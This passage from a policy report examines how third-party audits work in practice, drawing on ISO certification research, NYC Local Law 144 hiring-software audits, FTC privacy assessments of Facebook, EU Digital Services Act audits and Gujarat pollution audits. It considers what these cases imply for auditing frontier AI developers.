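The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that runs a certification programme for AI companies, has acknowledged a similar gap in its own controls. *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a foundation created by the Alliance announced an annex on catastrophic risk, aimed at failures that the existing controls don't fully address. The programme's second level combines an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with automated scoring of a company's answers to a questionnaire. Microsoft and the software company Zendesk reached this level within weeks of the launch, according to the same article.

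For claims about how a system behaves, Brown proposes a different kind of engagement, under ISAE 3000, the general international standard for auditing things other than past financial accounts. The auditor gives an opinion on a specific claim against criteria that must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A claim that selection rates stay within a stated tolerance across demographic groups could qualify, but "the system is fair" is too vague. Such an opinion would answer the question customers actually have. However, Brown concedes that criteria for most technical claims about AI do not exist yet, the same obstacle Brundage and colleagues met with their assurance levels.

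### What ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 changed

Whether certification improves anything beyond paperwork is difficult to measure, because companies choose to be certified. Suppose that well-run factories cut their emissions by 10 percent and badly run ones by 2 percent, with or without a certificate. If 80 percent of certified factories are well run but only 30 percent of uncertified ones are, the average reductions are

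certified: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 percent

uncertified: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 percent

Certified factories come out four points ahead although the certificate did nothing. Every study below has to deal with this selection bias somehow.

One of the best-known studies of ISO 14001, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), examined more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulates as major sources of air pollution. It found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), by the same authors, covered about 3,700 facilities and found that certified ones also complied better with environmental regulations. The studies accounted for each facility's past record and modelled the decision to seek certification together with its results. These corrections depend on assumptions about why facilities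 certify. For example, a new manager who cares about pollution could both seek certification and cut emissions, and the data would not show that the manager was the cause.

The title refers to weak enforcement. ISO 14001 requires outside audits but doesn't require the findings to be published. Potoski and Prakash therefore had reason to expect shirking, which makes the positive result more impressive. They suggest that companies have a reason to protect the standard's good reputation.

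An average can hide large differences between certified facilities. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compare facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly with ones that implemented it poorly. The thorough implementers had better environmental performance, though all held the same certificate. Selection is a problem here too, since a competent plant is likely both to implement a standard well and to pollute less. Whatever the cause, a customer couldn't tell from the certificate which kind of facility it was dealing with.

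For *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organisations in Canada. He found much ceremonial behaviour, meant to show auditors that the organisation conformed, while daily work remained only loosely connected to the management system. Interviews like his can reveal practices that emissions data cannot, such as staff updating documents shortly before an audit. Nine organisations are too few to show how common the behaviour is, and those that agree to be studied may differ from those that refuse.

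In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching ISO 9001 adopters with similar non-adopters. Adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more than at the matched companies, and pay rose faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching removes differences that researchers can observe, such as size and industry, but not a company's private expectation of a large new contract, which might be why it wanted the certificate.

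These results conflict less than they seem to. Potoski and Prakash found a modest average improvement, as one would expect if some facilities implemented the standard properly and others only superficially, as Boiral and also Aravind and Christmann describe. Levine and Toffel mostly measured business success, which a certificate can improve by attracting customers even if the product stays the same. Timing may also matter, because studies published in 2005 could observe only the first few years of ISO 14001. Early adopters of a management programme tend to use it more seriously than later ones, as Westphal, Gulati and Shortell found in hospitals.

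A later study by Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) gives a clearer answer because the companies didn't choose to be examined. California's workplace safety regulator picked some businesses for inspection at random. Injury rates at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to comparable workplaces that the regulator had not picked, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The study shows that an outside examination can reduce harm, but it provides little direct evidence about certificates, because the inspectors could impose penalties and an ISO certifier cannot.

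ISO/IEC 42001 has a short record for researchers to study, since certifiers issued the first certificates in 2024. A convincing study would compare each company before and after certification on an outcome the standard is supposed to affect, such as the rate of serious incidents. It would also collect the scope statements, so as not to credit the certificate with improvements in products it never covered. There will never be enough frontier developers for a large sample. Smaller AI companies could provide a large sample, but most don't train models that might help someone build a weapon, so the findings would apply mainly to ordinary faults such as biased or inaccurate outputs.

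### The allegations against Delve

In all these studies, auditors at least visited the companies and examined something. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former customer, accused the American start-up Delve of generating fake compliance reports and alleged that its "US-based auditors" were fronts for foreign certification mills, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve, which had reached a valuation of $300 million, sells software that automates compliance with security and privacy rules, including SOC 2. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds the allegation that different clients received identical audit reports. Neither publication independently confirmed the accusations.

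Delve denies the allegations. Its founders called the posts a smear campaign by someone who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen company data, and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with out-of-context screenshots. The company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Templates could explain some of the similarity, since SOC 2 reports share much of their wording. But if the reports contained identical test results for companies with different systems, templates would not explain them.

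In Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, concedes that the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard" and promises a new network of auditors and free repeat audits for every customer. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, parted ways with Delve. Several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, said they were moving to competitors.

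The allegations concern security and privacy compliance at young software companies, and none of the three accounts connects Delve with a frontier developer or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The allegations matter for AI because the commercial pressures are similar. A start-up that needs a report to close a sale wants it quickly, and Delve advertised speed. The customer asking for the report often checks only that it exists. Delve's promise of a new auditor network also suggests that it helped connect clients with auditors, which would have given the auditors a reason to please Delve as well as the client. Publishing how many customers passed the repeat audits could settle part of the dispute.

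## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers employers that use AI to screen job applicants. ISO certification is usually voluntary, but these audits are mandatory, at least on paper. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, after two public hearings on the detailed rules, as CIO Dive reported. Researchers have since counted the published audits, recalculated their results and interviewed the auditors, making this the most closely studied AI audit mandate.

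### What the law asks of employers

Each year, an employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor measure how its software treats applicants of different sexes and racial groups, and post a summary on its website. It must also notify applicants. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, the notice must describe the qualifications the tool assesses, the data it uses and the employer's policy on keeping data, and explain how to request another process or an accommodation. The employer can refuse to provide another process unless some other law requires one, for example because of a disability.

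The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. It can penalise an employer for not holding or publishing an audit, but not for a bad result. As Wright, Muenster and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024), the law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be, and an employer may keep using a tool even if the audit shows that it disadvantages a group. The law relies on publicity instead. In theory, job seekers will avoid employers with poor results, and employers will look for fairer software to protect their reputations and avoid discrimination suits.

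The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, an employer meets this test if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer chooses whom to interview by score alone, while another rents the same program but gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight. Only the first needs an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so in practice employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out". Job seekers have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

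*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it. This history fits well with Edelman's theory that companies help to supply the meaning of the laws that govern them, though here they did some of this before the rules were final.

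### Calculating an impact ratio

For software that selects applicants, the auditor first divides the number of people in a group who advance by the number who applied. Dividing this selection rate by the rate for the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, use the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's impact ratio is

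(40 / 100) ÷ (50 / 100) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination worth investigating. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't mention it, but employers know that a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone sue them.

Now suppose that another 20 people applied without stating their sex. Gerchick and colleagues estimate how much such gaps could matter by assigning all the missing applicants to one group. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120. If all 20 advanced, it would be 60 out of 120. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be as low as

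(40 / 120) ÷ 0.5 = 0.67

or as high as

(60 / 120) ÷ 0.5 = 1

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the 116 audits, from 44 published reports, that they had found by early November 2024. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants had missing data than known data. Where the audits disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption. It would fall to 28 percent if the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex.

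Pooling can also change the result. The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a retailer advances 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. A bank sets a different cut-off score and advances 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women. The pooled ratio is

(230 / 500) ÷ (250 / 500) = 0.46 ÷ 0.5 = 0.92

The retailer can post 0.92, and a woman applying there can't find out that the figure comes mostly from the bank's data. According to Wright and colleagues, an employer that relies on pooled data must contribute some of its own. But Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much data the employer had contributed, and they think it could in theory be none.

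When a tool only scores applicants, the audit can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. The auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, which the published audit would not show.

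If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead, as auditors did in 16 percent of the reports. One audit used applicant scores produced by a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither result is much evidence of how the software treats real applicants.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues looked for audits as a job seeker would. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of mostly companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, plus leading internship providers. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings, then emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. The table gives the final counts.

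| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The counts may be slightly low, because the students didn't submit applications and couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The students' difficulties suggest that few applicants would find an audit even if one existed. In searches that found no audit, the students clicked through an average of 19 pages.

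The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or received a bad result and kept it private. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but the researchers could not check this.

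In the audits that employers posted, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The software may really have been that fair, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that, in their experience, many tools on the market violate the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups and didn't reply when Wright and colleagues asked about it.

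Withholding a bad audit can be rational. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The law thus gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to hide them. Some still publish poor results, since 53 percent of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger and later collection included at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so most of them can be high even when one falls below that level.

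### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, AI Audits USA reports. These are only potential violations, and a single company could account for several, but a few borderline cases can't explain such a large difference.

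The department relied mainly on complaints, and many complaints would never have reached it. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, operators misrouted 75 percent of them. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. The department also had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing, according to the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants know least about those employers and are therefore least likely to complain about them.

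The review made 13 recommendations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department committed to adopting most of them. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits of hiring software and would gain from stricter enforcement. Better handling of complaints would help, but to show that the law applies, the department would still have to establish how much weight an employer gives the software's score.

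### How auditors read the rules

An impact ratio is simple enough to calculate automatically. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to do this. The rules leave harder questions open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors have to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

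Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 42 experts and practitioners they had invited to discuss the audits. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some conducted it, some advised on how to fix the problems, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several did more than one of these. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the outcome but doesn't specify whether they may also advise the client. Two interviewees noted that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Another had found that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. Some employers had treated one of their own departments as the independent auditor.

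Auditors also had trouble getting data. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor that built the software often holds the data, and the law does not require the vendor to share it. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process, and others said non-disclosure agreements had blocked access. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

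Clients also resisted unwelcome results. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, with clients first saying they must have sent the wrong data. The same auditor said there was so little guidance on choosing data that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". The interviewees said they would not do this themselves, but interviews are unlikely to identify auditors who do, since dishonest auditors have little reason to volunteer or confess.

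Research on AI auditing more broadly suggests that these difficulties also occur outside New York. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing and interviewed 10 industry leaders for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They concluded that without common standards, outsiders can't easily verify a company's claim that its system has been audited. Daniel Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people in seven countries for *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing* (2024). Their interviewees struggled to interpret ambiguous regulations and lacked the staff and data they needed. The audits followed roughly the same stages as financial audits but rarely measured success or reported to the public.

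Local Law 144 does not define a good audit result or require a verdict, so auditors and vendors may apply their own standards. BABL AI judged whether a tool made by the company Eightfold had "passed" its audits, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool, but that may reflect which clients publish their audits rather than how strict the firm is. Another vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", which no audit under this law could establish.

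### Did employers change anything?

Some employers did change their practices. Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the audits had got clients thinking about responsible AI. Another said staff had learned from the resulting documents that they could have a say in how their company used AI. But the evidence for these changes comes from a few employers and from auditors describing their own clients.

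Nobody knows whether discrimination fell. An employer that abandons biased software may return to recruiters who are more biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure the recruiters' bias. Comparing audits over time doesn't settle the question either. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024, and some of the successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report. Employers often posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring every employer to submit its audits to a public register.

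### What carries over to frontier AI

Of the problems with New York's audits, scope applies most directly to frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, decides whether its policy requires an outside review, and as in New York, the company holds the relevant facts. But frontier developers are few and well-known, so outsiders would notice if one published no audit. They would find it harder to notice that an audit had left out an internal model.

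Frontier developers have the same reason as New York employers to hide bad results, because a critical audit could become evidence in a case like California's against OpenAI. A rule that requires publication but sets only a small penalty for not publishing may therefore produce a misleadingly favourable set of reports. Requiring developers to send every report to a regulator would reduce this bias, even if parts of the reports stayed confidential.

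Auditors should have easier access at a frontier developer, which controls its own models and training records and can choose to open them to an auditor. New York's auditors often had to negotiate with a vendor that was not their client. Their experience is a better guide to how legally required audits would work at businesses that build products on a frontier developer's model than at the developer itself.

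Frontier AI auditors have no fixed formula like the impact ratio, and New York's experience suggests that one would solve only part of their problem. For example, a law could require developers to report the share of internal AI use that their monitoring covers, but it would still have to specify which models and months to count and how to handle missing logs.

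## Audits of online platforms ordered by law

New York's law on hiring software gave auditors a formula, though they disagreed about much of the law. US and EU regulators have ordered large technology companies to hire auditors for duties that can't be reduced to a ratio, such as running a sound privacy programme or limiting harm to public debate. Facebook has been audited under both systems, and in each the auditors relied heavily on the company's own account of what it had to do.

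### Facebook's assessor and management's assertions

In 2011, Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had broken its privacy promises to users. The resulting order, which took effect in August 2012, required Facebook to have a "comprehensive privacy program" and to have an independent outsider assess it every two years. The FTC's head of consumer protection, David Vladeck, said auditors would make sure that companies under such orders kept the commitments in their privacy policies.

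Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In its report for the two years to February 2015, PwC (2018) states that it examined "Management's Assertion" that the programme was in place and its controls effective, "based on Company-specific criteria". Facebook therefore supplied both the assertion and the criteria PwC used to check it.

*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains how little an audit ordered by the FTC could involve. Megan Gray, a former FTC employee then working at DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google, studied the redacted assessments of Facebook and Google. Both companies had chosen a form of audit called attestation, in which management selects the criteria. Both used customised checklists instead of the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles. Google's checklist had seven points,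 including that the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. An auditor could confirm these without finding out what happened to users' data.

PwC described its procedures at Facebook as inquiry, observation and inspection or examination. Gray notes that an "inquiry" can mean asking employees questions that repeat management's assertions. It can also mean a searching interview, and the redactions make it hard to tell which PwC conducted. Gray found no sign in the assessments that either company had mapped where users' information went, inside or outside the business. Without a map, she argues, an assessor can hardly tell whether data has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

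### A clean opinion after Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign, harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users, according to the privacy group EPIC (2018). MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* notes that Facebook knew about the harvesting in 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded in its 2017 assessment, which EPIC obtained in redacted form, that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough in the two years to 11 February 2017 to provide reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

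PwC based this opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", so it may have been correct by that standard. If Facebook's criteria required only a procedure for dealing with outside apps, Facebook could meet them even while an app's developer passed the data on. Gray observes that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems a company overlooked, and that an auditor who starts from management's list will rarely find them.

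In 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks. PwC had told the FTC nearly the opposite in assessments the agency itself had ordered. The case was settled, so no court ruled on which of them was right, but the FTC had evidently stopped trusting the assessments.

### What the 2019 order changed

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which a court approved in April 2020. The assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and must not rely primarily on management's assertions, according to the FTC (2019). Facebook may not mislead the assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove. A board committee that excludes management must discuss privacy risks with the assessor, sometimes without managers present, and can dismiss the assessor only if the FTC agrees. Mark Zuckerberg must certify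 every quarter that the company complies with the required privacy programme, and a false certification would expose him to civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019) majority's statement.

These terms address the evidence and the assessor's job security, both of which were weak before. No regulator protects evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI from dismissal.

The results are harder to judge. The FTC later proposed tightening the order again, alleging among other things that coding errors had let children using Messenger Kids chat with contacts their parents had not approved. Meta, formerly Facebook, denies violating any order and argues that the FTC already knew about the error when the order was entered. The alleged misrepresentations about Messenger Kids ended in July 2019, before the new assessments began, so they are a poor test of those assessments. The FTC also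 alleges that the company misrepresented a 90-day limit on data sharing and continued to do so under the new order.

### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they comply with the law. Their duties include finding and reducing "systemic risks", a term that the EU's rules for general-purpose AI also use. The auditor must provide "a reasonable level of assurance", as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes. This is the higher of the two levels of assurance in financial auditing.

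The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text of the law in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The company then publishes an implementation report on what it has done about the recommendations.

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI.

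### Duties with no agreed measure

Many of the DSA's duties depend on words the law does not define. For example, a platform must suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but the law gives no number. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found very few interpretations by the auditors themselves in the first round of reports. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added "Management's definition" where one existed. Its contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

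Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven infringements in a year, and seven led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous to offenders. EY could establish whether Facebook applied its threshold, but EY does not say whether seven is too many. The disclosure is still useful because a regulator or rival can now challenge the number. Deloitte, also a DSA auditor, acknowledges in *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* that platforms interpreted terms differently.

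Systemic risk is the hardest area to audit. Platforms have to assess the effects of their services on fundamental rights, public health and civic discourse, and Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a process existed and the paperwork was in order. Platforms must also do a new assessment before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do one. In these recommendations, the auditors did not say that any particular launch should have triggered an assessment, because they would have had to decide what "critical" means.

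In the 2025 round of audits, 87 percent of platforms received a positive opinion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, but only 32 percent received one on identifying and assessing the risks, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). On the second requirement, another 45 percent received a positive opinion with comments, 5 percent failed and 18 percent got no conclusion.

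Auditors were also cautious about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. EY stated in its audit of YouTube that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar language. EY inspected YouTube's documentation and code and confirmed that the main parameters matched what the company told the public. This checks the company's honesty, but it doesn't establish whether the system spreads disinformation.

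### The auditors' defence

Auditors argue that they cannot invent criteria the law leaves open. EY treated "defining ambiguous terms" as Meta's responsibility. The EU's detailed rules for these audits give this position some support, since they require auditors to define their criteria using information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the law's broad and subjective wording and wants further guidance. If each audit firm chose its own threshold, two platforms with identical practices could also get opposite results.

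Holznagel replies that the law tells auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, and that an auditor who adopts the platform's interpretation is assessing compliance with something else. He thinks a platform's benchmarks can settle how to measure a duty but not what the duty means. Auditors might disagree about the meaning, as lower courts do, but he thinks their disagreements can help regulators, companies and critics work towards a shared one. FTI's audit of X gives a small example of an auditor interpreting the law. The DSA requires terms and conditions to be in clear and intelligible language, so FTI applied readability tests and disclosed the benchmark it used.

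Holznagel's argument is more convincing for simple duties, where an auditor can explain a reasonable minimum and let others contest it. For risks to civic discourse, a numerical minimum set by an accounting firm would have little authority, so the auditors' request for guidance is fair. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, provided some in July 2025 when it issued guidelines on protecting minors. Under the guidelines, a user's own statement of age is no longer sufficient, so an auditor can now compare a platform's age checks with a standard the platform didn't write. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies made this comparison themselves in their 2026 risk reports.

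### No opinion during an investigation

Many auditors also decline to judge any duty that the Commission is investigating. In the first round, EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions at Facebook and KPMG on six at TikTok. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this in many cases, on the grounds that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

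Holznagel finds no legal basis for these gaps. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. The audit rules also require tests where an auditor has reasonable doubts, and Holznagel argues that an open investigation is a reason for doubt. On his reading, an auditor should test more in the areas where EY and KPMG stopped. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally responded to the practice as of December 2025.

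In X's first audit, FTI gave opinions despite the Commission's open investigation, and it was the only auditor in the first round to issue negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected these risks. X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the written assessment.

In its implementation report, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as the big firms. BDO withheld judgement on the duties under investigation, and KPMG reports that the remaining opinions on X were all positive or positive with comments.

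X may have had other reasons to change auditors, and some EU audit regimes require rotation. A new auditor is also not always more lenient. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, and by 2026 its auditor was FTI. AliExpress rated its fraud risk as "very low", but FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were sufficiently effective.

### More demanding or more routine

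The table compares the first two rounds. KPMG, which compiled most of the figures, is one of the auditors.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 in an early count, about 16 in a later one | 19 |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative on notifying people of decisions about reported content | 15% | 43% |

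The early count in Compact's *From regulation to reality* combined adverse opinions with qualified ones, in which the auditor objects only to specific matters. In 2025, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive overall opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX published no report. If nearly every company fails, the overall opinion distinguishes them no better than if they all passed. The opinions are also inconsistent. KPMG found that X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although auditors cited the same reason for giving Facebook and Instagram no opinion.

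The results for individual duties suggest improvement, but the shares for each year add up to 100 percent without the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. This can make a platform look better than it is. Suppose an auditor reviews 100 duties and finds 10 breaches. The next year nothing has changed, but the auditor withholds an opinion on six of the 10. The negative share falls from 10 percent to

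4 / (90 + 4) = 4.3 percent

Some of the improvement is probably real. The share of negative audit opinions on the explanations that platforms give users for removing or restricting content fell from 26 to 5 percent. Several platforms stopped showing any advertisements to minors, and others added contact points and languages partway through the audit year. The audits may not have caused all of these changes, since the Commission had also sent 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations. KPMG found little evidence so far that fixes to content moderation would last.

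Negative opinions on decision notices rose from 15 to 43 percent, which shows that a second audit isn't necessarily more lenient. Either the auditors tested more strictly or more platforms failed, perhaps including some of the four audited for the first time. These notices are easy to check, because an auditor can see whether one went out on time and explained how to appeal. On systemic risk, auditors mainly asked for more formal documentation in both years. Repeating the audits seems to have made them more demanding on duties that can be counted, but more routine on others, such as managing systemic risk.

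Some third-round reports were still unpublished on 1 December 2026, so a full count of the opinions was not yet possible. Among the available reports, KPMG again withheld opinions at TikTok, including on the protection of minors. The Commission's guidelines had given KPMG a standard for judging this, but an open investigation stopped it from reaching a conclusion. Deloitte excluded seven areas at Shein for the same reason. FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site. Several companies also changed how they score their risks, which makes it harder to tell whether anything has improved.

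The Commission opened a public call for evidence on 4 December 2026 for its evaluation of the DSA and aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The Commission could use the evaluation to decide whether auditors may keep withholding opinions during its investigations.

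## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the question of who pays

When X replaced the auditor that had criticised it, outsiders could not tell whether the criticism was the reason. Most evidence on auditors has this weakness, because companies choose their auditors and nobody records why. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists avoided the problem by randomly choosing which factories could pick their own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that changing auditors' incentives made them report their readings more honestly and reduced pollution.

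### Audits for sale

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits, and ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) describe the scheme in an earlier draft of their paper. In the part of the scheme they studied, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured pollutants and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board could close a plant that broke the terms of its permit.

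The scheme had several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The Board certified each audit team and reconsidered the certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But the Board's reviews of auditors were mostly a formality. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, although a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting.

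### What the researchers changed

Working with the Board, the researchers selected 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned half of them to a new audit system. They then removed plants that turned out to be exempt from audits, which left 233 in the new system and 240 in the old one, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent technical agency also made unannounced visits, known as back-checks, to measure a random sample of the same pollutants at the same points. The researchers set no specific penalty for inaccurate readings in the first year, but linked auditors' pay to accuracy from the start of the second.

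In the final season, the agency also back-checked some plants in the old system to show how inaccurate ordinary audits were. At the end of the second year, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

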